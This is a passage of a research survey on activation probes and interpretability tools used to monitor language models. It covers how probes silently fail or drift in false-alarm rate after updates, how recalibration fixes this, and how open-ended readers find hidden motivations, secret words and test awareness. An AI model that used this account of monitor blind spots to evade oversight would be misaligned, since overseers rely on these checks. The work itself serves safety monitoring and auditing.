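Sadeghi and Becker tested a wider gap in time by carrying probes between Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, and Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026. The probes kept at least 81% of their above-chance AUC in both directions. But the conditions were favourable, because truthfulness and sentiment are easy to read in all three of their models, where native probes reach AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and the largest model has 12 billion parameters.

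## The case for rechecking every probe after an update

Researchers who move a probe to a different model usually test it there, because they don't assume it will work. They tend to be less careful when a model already in use is updated, because the old probe still runs, even if it is no longer accurate. Those who want every probe rechecked after an update think this makes updates more dangerous than moves to a different model.

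Their argument starts from the probe's test score, which measures how well the probe works on activations from one set of model weights. Further training changes those weights to improve what the model writes. Ordinary training doesn't require the activations to stay where they were when the researcher fitted the probe, as long as the outputs are right. If the activations move, the probe can stop working without any error message. A broken harmfulness probe may keep returning low scores, just as a working one does when nobody asks for anything harmful.

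### Four concepts under twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with linear probes for four concepts. The harmfulness probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, the privacy probe detects personal information, and the refusal probe separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. The high-stakes probe separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic texts built from matched templates. All four sets of labels describe the text. Even the "refusal" labels are based on whether a request is unsafe, not on whether the model refuses it. Updating the model therefore doesn't change the labels, so any loss in performance must come from the probes.

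Each concept had up to 1,000 texts, with 70% used for training. Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers, on different subsamples, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways, and scored the same probes on the same test texts.

Five of the updates are forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it is cheaper to run. Three are fine-tunes with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves an original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices beside it. Apart from a scaling factor, the model then uses

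$$W' = W + BA.$$

Duan's adapters have rank 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a square matrix of width 3,584, this is about 115,000 trained numbers, compared with 12.8 million in $W$. Three separate fine-tunes taught the model to follow general instructions, to refuse safely, and to rewrite text without personal information. Three further updates use the same adapters merged permanently into $W$. The last update uses QLoRA to train a safety adapter on top of a quantized model.

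Three of the quantized versions weren't publicly available for Gemma. That left 2,520 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and subsample, which Duan calls cells. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and an unusable probe as one with an AUC below 0.70 after the update. Every probe in the count had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
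|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantized weights and activations (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantized models, 1.9% of cells had a large drop and no probe became unusable. When Duan moved the cutoff for a large drop anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, quantization stayed below 7% and every kind of LoRA stayed above 35%. Duan attributes the difference to engineers designing quantization to preserve what the model computes, a constraint that fine-tuning lacks. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage must come from the change in the weights and not from how the software applies it. *Detecting Safety Training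 Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gives an indirect hint that quantization is mild. One model's score for how well harmful prompts separate was 1.32 at both 16 and 4 bits, but that score doesn't come from a frozen probe.

The concept being probed mattered almost as much as the update. Large drops affected 57% of cells for privacy, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad distinction such as harm. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also retrained how the models handle personal information, which probably added to the privacy drops. But teaching the models to refuse did little harm to the refusal probe, so the topic of a fine-tune doesn't reliably predict which probes it will break.

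The two models are small, and one of the four concepts is synthetic. Leaving out the high-stakes probe changes little, with large drops still affecting 2.5% of quantization cells, 48% of LoRA cells and 59% of QLoRA cells. A more serious limitation is that the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only four adapters per model, and results from different layers or subsamples of the same fine-tuned model are far from independent. Duan did repeat the safety fine-tune with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024. The 43% figure describes these fine-tunes well but is at best a rough guide to the effect of another fine-tune.

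### When the ranking survives and the alarm fails

AUC may be too lenient a measure for this purpose. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of benign prompts flagged, over every possible threshold. A deployed monitor must flag few benign prompts, so it works at the far left of that curve. The region where the false alarm rate is below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC, so a probe could lose all its detection there while its AUC fell by only 0.01, far less than Duan's large drop.

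Duan also recorded recall, the share of positive examples caught, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the high-stakes probe, median AUC fell by 0.014 and median recall by 11.7 percentage points. For the harmfulness probe, they fell by 0.024 and 10 points. The recall figures are noisy because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-alarm rate amounts to only one or two texts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues regard ordinary AUC as unreliable at the low false-alarm rates that production needs, so their 2025 Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compares detectors only at rates between 0.1% and 10%.

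Recall at 1% still assumes that somebody finds the right threshold again after the update. If the threshold stays frozen along with the probe, a worse failure is possible. Suppose that benign prompts get scores centred on 0 and harmful prompts get scores centred on 3, both normally distributed with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and that the alarm goes off above $T = 1.5$. The share of benign prompts flagged is

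$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.5) \approx 7\%,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and spread of the benign scores, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The probe catches 93% of harmful prompts, and its AUC is about 0.98. Now suppose an update raises every score by 1. All the prompts keep their order, so the AUC doesn't change at all. But the benign scores now centre on 1, and the false-alarm rate is $1 - \Phi(0.5)$, or about 31%.

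A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. If every score falls by 1, false alarms drop below 1%, and the probe catches only 69% of harmful prompts. The AUC stays at 0.98. The people running the monitor get fewer complaints from users and may well conclude that it has improved.

Both kinds of shift occur in real updates. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained harmfulness probes on open models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They froze the probes and thresholds, then swapped in another public version of the model. The table gives six of their 18 tests. The first four use one set of safety prompts, and the last two use another.

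| Update | False alarms after, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17× | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8× | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2× | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6× | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06× | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
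| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9× | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, average false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17 is an average of ratios over many random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages, which is about 15.) A service with a million harmless prompts a day would have about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. In the fifth row, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, with hardly any false alarms to suggest that something was wrong.

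False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell to half or less in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria. Eight of the ten tests where false alarms at least doubled were among the nine that started from base models, nearly all of which moved to an instruct version. The other nine tests mostly started from instruct models, and three of them failed, including the one where false alarms fell. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they can't tell whether the move from base to instruct or the formatting caused the difference.

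The size of an update was a poor predictor of how much it increased false alarms. After Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on safety data for only 25 steps, false alarms at the worst layer reached 21 times the target. After 100 steps, they were at about 10 times the target. Fine-tuning on general instructions for 25 steps gave 1.6 times. These are single training runs, so the order could be partly luck. Similarity between the old and new activations wasn't a much better predictor. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had a CKA similarity of at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but false alarms still tripled.

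Studies disagree about how much AUC falls. The median change in Shire and Kim's fine-tunes was about −0.009, compared with Duan's −0.037 for LoRA, and Tsatsos found little loss when moving probes to distilled models. But Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos saw ordinary probes lose 5 to 10 points of AUC after short refusal fine-tunes of Qwen2.5. Bakker and Louizos used XSTest, the same prompt collection on which Duan's refusal probes hardly changed. Shire and Kim can't explain why their results differ from Duan's and from Bakker and Louizos's. The reason may be that Shire and Kim average activations over many tokens, which could smooth out changes that a probe on the last token picks up, but nobody has tested this. For now, a team has to measure how much a given fine-tune lowers its probes' AUC.

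### Drift that a new probe can undo

Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC lost after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had erased the concept from the activations, the new probes would have done no better than the old ones. The concept was still readable with a linear probe, but along a different direction. This is called representational drift, and it makes the failure much less alarming if someone detects it.

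These fine-tunes were also not intended to fool a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that when developers train a model against a fixed probe, the probe loses its value, while one they continuously refit stays informative.

Duan could even repair the old probes without labels. Like the maps between unrelated models, Duan's map $A$ needs only unlabelled prompts run through both versions, and it converts the new activations back into the old ones. The frozen probe $h$ then reads the mapped activation:

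$$\text{score}(x) = h\big(A\,\phi'(x)\big),$$

where $\phi'(x)$ is the updated model's activation for text $x$. Of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111.

The standard for "repaired" was lenient, since a cell only had to regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70, but the typical repair was much better. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the map brought them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes ended slightly above where they started. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations or used a random rotation as the map, the probes got worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models prompt by prompt. A team therefore needs the old model, or activations saved from it, to make the repair.

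Repairing a probe's ranking may not restore its false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the map on their own updates and fine-tunes, 27 cases in all. The AUC was fine in every case, but the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 with a ridge regression and in 13 with a rotation. A team that applies Duan's repair and checks only the AUC could end up with a probe that ranks prompts well but gives its reviewers far too many false alarms.

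Moving the threshold is simpler. Shire and Kim kept 1,000 of the benign prompts from the original calibration, ran them through the updated model, and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. In the nine tests that started from base models, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) likewise keeps the probe frozen and recalibrates its threshold with benign prompts only.

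Moving the threshold doesn't restore lost detection. With its threshold reset, the Mistral-7B probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic for which the team set the threshold. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission from October 2026 in which benign prompts from a different population left the false-alarm rate off target.

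The same stored prompts can show whether there is a problem. Shire and Kim put the mean and spread of the benign scores, before and after the update, into the formula from the worked example. Across all the layers in their first nine tests, the formula flagged 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule built from Duan's AUC criteria flagged 2%. Counting how many stored prompts set off the alarm did about as well as the formula (94% and 89%), so there is little reason to do anything more elaborate.

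A recheck therefore needs two measurements. Benign prompts are enough to show whether the threshold has shifted, but measuring how much the probe still catches requires labelled harmful prompts. Both measurements are also worth making after quantization, because Duan's reassuring figures for it cover only AUC, not false alarms at a frozen threshold.

### Choosing which probes to check first

A team with many probes and frequent fine-tunes may not be able to check them all at once, so Duan tried to predict each probe's loss before running the updated model. The predictors used the concept, the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original scores, and the geometry of the old activations, such as the distance between the two classes' averages. Duan compared them with simple lookup tables, such as the average past loss for that update, layer and concept.

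The hardest test was to leave out a whole family of updates during training and then rank the probes by expected loss under that family. The best predictor's rankings had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, against 0.58 for the best lookup table. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.62 when a concept was left out of training, and 0.67 and 0.64 when a model was left out. The gain in the model test fell short of the 0.05 that Duan had set in advance as the threshold for success. That test is also weak evidence of how a predictor would do on a third model, because there were only two models and each predictor could learn from only one.

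The rankings can still save work. By using the predictor to choose the riskiest 30% of cells to recheck, Duan found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than with the alternatives. Duan recommends using it to decide what to check first, but warns against using it to skip the check. Because it predicts changes in AUC, it would not help with the threshold failures that Shire and Kim found.

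Predicting which probes need rechecking may not save much work. Probes that share test texts can use the activations from a single run of the model, and scoring each probe on them takes almost no compute. Prediction is more useful when a check needs new labelled texts, which take effort to collect.

### What developers say about updates

Published accounts of probes in production concentrate on changes in what users send. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted error on validation data, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. Attacks are so rare compared with ordinary prompts that even a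 small rise in the false alarm rate would leave real alarms heavily outnumbered. Shire and Kim's results are worrying for this kind of monitor.

Kramár and colleagues found that a simple linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in very long ones, and they designed new kinds of probe to fix this. They also tested long conversations and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. These tests all vary the text while the model stays the same. They recommend saving activations to disk so that new probes can be tried quickly. Those activations come from one version of the model, so a team would have to regenerate them after an update, though it could keep the prompts.

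They also combine the probe with a language model. Prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, prompts above an upper threshold count as attacks, and the language model judges those in between. If an update shifted the scores, it would also change the share of prompts that go to the language model, and so the cost of running the system. A sudden change in that share might be a useful warning sign, at least for shifts large enough to stand out from ordinary changes in traffic.

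Privacy probes, the most fragile in Duan's test, are also heading for production. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* describes probes that label each token by the type of personal information it contains. Because real personal data is sensitive, the company trained them entirely on synthetic text. They may work less well on real messages as a result, but rechecking them should be easier, since synthetic examples can be kept and rerun after every update without exposing anybody's details.

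Outsiders are in a weaker position to recheck probes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that developers update deployed models in discrete steps, with little transparency about how often. Each release is a natural occasion to recheck, but someone outside the company may not know that a release has happened.

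Security software offers a precedent. Shire and Kim cite work by Berlin, who recalibrates a detector on benign examples at every model release so that a given threshold keeps the same false-alarm rate. Doing the same for a probe would take one run over the stored prompts, which uses little compute compared with training the update.

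## The case for searching each new model afresh

Rechecking can keep an old set of probes accurate, but it can't add a probe for a concept nobody thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, sometimes answered English messages in other languages for no apparent reason. Probes for harmfulness, privacy and refusal would not have revealed the cause, however well maintained. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training data using a tool that has no list of concepts.

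Those who want a fresh search think the most important failures are the ones old labels miss. A label set covers what people thought worth naming when they made it, and a new model may go wrong in a way nobody had in mind.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) divide interpretability tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input when someone checks whether a text mentions dogs or tries to make a model less sycophantic, and an output when someone asks which concepts predict clicks on a headline. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones.

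Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had a run of disappointing results. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task they trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on SAE features computed from those activations. The classifiers trained on SAE features had no advantage, even when examples were scarce, mislabelled or mostly of one class. In AxBench's comparison, four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting concepts, and both prompting and fine-tuning beat SAEs at steering. In response to this research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority.

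Peng and colleagues find the detection results unsurprising because an SAE rebuilds each activation imperfectly. Its features contain less information than the original activation, so anyone who already has labels does better with the original. But an SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts, which a classifier can't.

The evidence cited for discovery includes a method that uses sparse autoencoders to find concepts that predict clicks on headlines or partisanship in congressional speeches. Features learned from the speeches include criticism of Congress for doing nothing, postal reform, and people named Katie or Kathryn. A political scientist listing concepts by hand might have included postal reform, but almost certainly not those names. The evidence also includes work at Anthropic on which concepts a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

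These successes are harder to evaluate than the failures. A detection task has known correct answers, so a method can score badly on it. Nobody has a complete list of what a model represents while it writes a poem, so researchers can check the concepts an SAE finds but can't count the ones it misses.

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts clicks. A large set of old labels is often enough to find this out, as long as the search covers all of them.

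### How a search found a habit of Grok-4

For example, researchers used an SAE to compare Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B with other models. They wanted to know what was distinctive about each model's answers, without deciding in advance what to look for. They sampled 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out different models, and had every model answer the opening prompts.

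The researchers then ran all the answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, for which Goodfire had trained an SAE with about 65,000 features. For each answer, they recorded the highest activation of every feature, which gave a list of about 65,000 numbers. The features that differed most between one model's answers and the others' served as rough hypotheses. A language model rewrote these as plain statements, and a judge model read the answers and counted how often each statement was true.

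Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities and offered several interpretations more often than the other models. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton, then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 replied that there was no basket in the riddle, so the literal answer was zero, and gave other answers in case "basket" meant the carton or the question contained a mistake. GPT-OSS-120B used tables unusually often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often began with phrases such as "Of course!". On average, the properties found for each model were 26 to 47 percentage points more common in its answers than in those of its closest rival, depending on the model.

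The researchers also gave the answers directly to a language model and asked it to find differences. The differences it found were less pronounced, and this approach used 25.3 million tokens, compared with 3.5 million for the SAE method. The judge's final check was still necessary because feature labels can be misleading. In a trial on texts rewritten to sound organized, one of the top three features was labeled as being about Qt, a software framework.

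This was a discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, since nobody had named the habit in advance. But it was also a case of reuse, because the dictionary and its labels came from Llama 3.3 and stayed frozen while the researchers applied them to other models' answers. It would have been very hard to find a habit that Llama's dictionary had no feature for. Because the method uses only text, it works on closed models but can't find anything that a model represents without writing it down.

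### Natural language autoencoders

To find concepts that nobody has labeled yet, researchers have to examine the new model's own activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does this by describing activations in ordinary English instead of using a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses three copies of the model under study. The target copy stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives one activation where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a description made up of a few short fragments. The reconstructor must reproduce the original activation from that description alone.

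Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The score for the whole round trip is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give a range of about 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs of three Claude models. A good deal of each activation is therefore missing from the description, and each NLA reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

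The score doesn't require the description to be readable. To keep it in normal English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. They then penalize the verbalizer for moving far from that style. An NLA has no list of concepts, but it starts with Claude's habits of description. If a model had a concept with no short English name, the verbalizer might well describe it as something more familiar.

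In the language-switching case, the method's explanations suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, though the prompt contained nothing Russian. This led the researchers to training examples with translated prompts but untranslated responses.

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors with NLAs identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had caused it. Auditors without NLAs succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

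Most evidence on reuse and its alternatives comes from small open models, but these results come from closed production models. Outsiders can't repeat them on Claude, but Anthropic has released its training code and NLAs for several open models.

### Whether a useful description has to be true

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without describing it correctly. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "a wedding" for every activation from a legal contract, and used that phrase for nothing else. The reconstructor could learn this code and score very well. Training on Claude's summaries makes such a large error unlikely, but smaller ones occur. In one of Anthropic's examples, the explanation quoted a phrase about a white jacket, but the phrase wasn't in the text.

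Claims about a model's internal state are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can reread. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, NLA explanations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Anthropic's researchers supported this finding by steering the model and by editing prompts to make them more realistic, which changed the measure as they expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts, or just the formatting of benchmarks, would have reacted the same way.

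*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Chalnev that separates the two abilities. Explanations from Chalnev's system were good enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. This fits Peng and colleagues' distinction rather well, because the probes were trained to detect a known concept.

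Another approach is to generate example texts, which anyone can check by running them through the original model. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a language model to take a direction in activation space and write texts that strongly activate it. Training needs no labels because the reward is how closely the text's activations line up with the direction. A version built on Qwen3.6-27B wrote texts that activated 89% of SAE features it hadn't seen in training. It also recovered the hidden outputs of backdoors more often than a search through existing text did. The examples themselves are sound, but the user still has to work out what they have in common and could make a mistake there.

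Anthropic has moved further toward such tools despite their errors. Its interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, but it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

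Anthropic now runs production monitors built on open-ended readers, which are tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they can't yet replace other safeguards.

### Activation oracles and their blind spots

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An auditor might ask what secret a model is keeping, or what influenced its last answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes the design, which comes from Karvonen and colleagues. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, and each placeholder receives the activation of one token from the model under study. Training on many such questions teaches the oracle to answer from the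 activations.

Bersia and Gaintseva tested whether training an oracle on a particular model makes it better at reading that model. They fine-tuned 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Cooperative versions gave hints without saying the word, and strict versions refused to reveal it. They trained one oracle on the original Qwen3-8B and one on each fine-tuned version, then asked the oracles to name the secret words. The table shows the results for cooperative versions trained only on the guessing game.

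| Model on which the oracle trained | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Version hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Version hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on a model that was hiding "leaf" was worse at finding "leaf" than one trained on a model hiding "moon". The information reached the oracle, because a linear probe could still read the word from the oracle's own activations. The oracle failed later, when it turned those activations into an answer. It may have learned to ignore "leaf" because the word was present in the background throughout training, whatever the question.

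Building a fresh reader for every model has a serious problem. An auditor would hope to find any persistent hidden goal, but such a goal might be present throughout the reader's training. If it were missing from the reader's output, the auditor could easily conclude that the model didn't have it.

The old reader, trained before the fine-tuning and applied unchanged to the successor models, performed best in this experiment. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), also supports reusing old readers. They applied natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models without retraining the NLAs, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. When they had an NLA describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, the description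 revealed the secret word for most of their word-hiding models. Researchers can therefore search for new concepts with an old reader, at least after a light fine-tune.

The oracle results come from five planted words in one 8-billion-parameter model. With strict versions, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller. It isn't clear how often blind spots would arise for something less clearly defined than a secret word. But Bersia and Gaintseva had to know the right answers in advance to find these blind spots. Testing an open-ended reader requires a set of known concepts, so a fresh search still requires labels.

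### Reading one model with another model's tool

Few teams would have the resources to search afresh if every new model needed its own verbalizer, a language model trained to write feature labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains one to label an SAE feature from its direction alone, without example texts. For features from another model, an adapter first converts the direction into the verbalizer's activation space, so the same verbalizer can be reused.

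One researcher tried something similar with the NLAs that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. The researcher had the Qwen verbalizer describe 45 SAE features from Qwen, on subjects such as war, music and cooking. The researcher then mapped the features into Gemma's activation space, using a ridge regression fitted on Wikipedia sentences, and had the Gemma verbalizer describe them.

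The two descriptions of a feature usually resembled each other. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, a Gemma description was 0.16 closer to the Qwen description of the same feature than to the average Qwen description of the other features. Mixing in some of Gemma's average activation, which made the input more like what the verbalizer normally receives, raised this gap to 0.21. But the meaning sometimes shifted. The Gemma description of a feature that Neuronpedia labels "food and recipes" was about preparing mushrooms, and a researcher with only that description would have had no reason to doubt it.

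The experiment suggests that a reader can work on models other than the one it was trained on, though it used only one pair of models, and agreement between two verbalizers doesn't prove that either is right. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reader decoded larger models' activations better than verbalizers matched to those models did. If such results hold up, most of the work of a fresh search could be shared among many models. The searches would also share the reader's mistakes, just as models linked to Puri and colleagues' concept atlas share its mistaken labels.

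### Cost, and comparing one model with the next

Anthropic says NLAs take a lot of compute. Training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, and reading one activation means generating hundreds of tokens. At 200 tokens per activation, reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 2 million tokens of explanation to search. A linear probe would need only a few thousand multiplications per position. Anthropic therefore considers NLAs impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. An auditor has to choose which activations to read, and may choose the wrong ones when the problem is unexpected.

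Using the model's own neurons takes less compute because they need no further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the neurons' contributions to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering behaviour with them worked about as well as using trained methods. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning could also help an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison works for a successor fine-tuned from the old model, but a model trained from scratch has no earlier version of each neuron to compare.

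Results from fresh searches are hard to compare across models. Even two SAE dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different features. With free-text explanations, one model's might mention "a constructed scenario" and another's "an exam-like prompt", and somebody has to decide whether these mean the same thing. Anthropic had to choose test awareness as a category before it could report that signs of it appeared on 26% of benchmark problems. If the next model's rate were 40%, the increase could come from a change in the model or from its newly trained verbalizer.

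The Grok-4 comparison avoided this by passing every model's answers through the same frozen dictionary. For activations, a researcher who finds a new concept can write labelled texts for it and train a probe on each model. The concept then becomes another entry in a concept-label dataset.

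## How far concept representations move during training, tuning and conversation

How often people need to recheck a probe or search a model again depends on how far the model's representations move. They move during training, tuning and conversation, but by very different amounts, and the size of the movement also depends a good deal on how it is measured. Most studies use the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

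### Pretraining: meanings settle before directions

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during pretraining, and researchers can train an SAE dictionary on each one. Matching features between these dictionaries is hard because separately trained dictionaries number their features arbitrarily.

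In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed features through the training of models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They started each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one, so that each feature kept its number as it changed. Features for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the start. Features for broader concepts formed gradually. One of these, for user authentication, responds to both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". A feature's direction kept moving after its meaning had settled, and stabilized only late in training.

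Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a different method in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026). They trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features that were active on the same tokens. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training. By that point, the 50 or so longest-lived features in each model were already active on much the same tokens as in the finished model, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones.

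Putting those early directions back into the finished Pythia-160M model raised its prediction loss by 0.96 nats (the usual unit for this loss), from a normal level of about 2.9. Removing the features raised it by 0.90, so using the early directions was no better than leaving the features out. A developer who wants to monitor a concept throughout pretraining could keep the same labelled texts but would have to refit the probe many times.

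Stecher and colleagues found that, among features present at the 1% mark, those whose activity was spread more widely over different contexts were far more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the most widely spread quarter lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the least widely spread quarter. In Pythia-410M, 38% and 0.4% did. The larger model also settled slightly later, with 59% of its long-lived features present at the 1% mark, compared with 73% in the smaller model. Two small models of similar size are not enough to establish a trend.

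Some of the apparent births and deaths of features are probably artefacts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. In one comparison, on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. The mismatch was worse for TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of features active per token and which Stecher and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues' method may instead miss new features, because each dictionary is inherited from the previous checkpoint. The finding that meanings settle before directions is more convincing because both methods produced it.

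Stecher and colleagues also counted a feature as alive only if it was active on at least 0.5% of tokens. In the Neuronpedia dictionary of 131,000 features described earlier, the average feature is active on about one token in 1,100, or 0.09%, so it would count as dead. Concepts that matter for safety are often rarer still. The long-lived features in the early layers mostly concern word forms and fragments of characters, so they are little evidence of when a concept like blackmail would settle.

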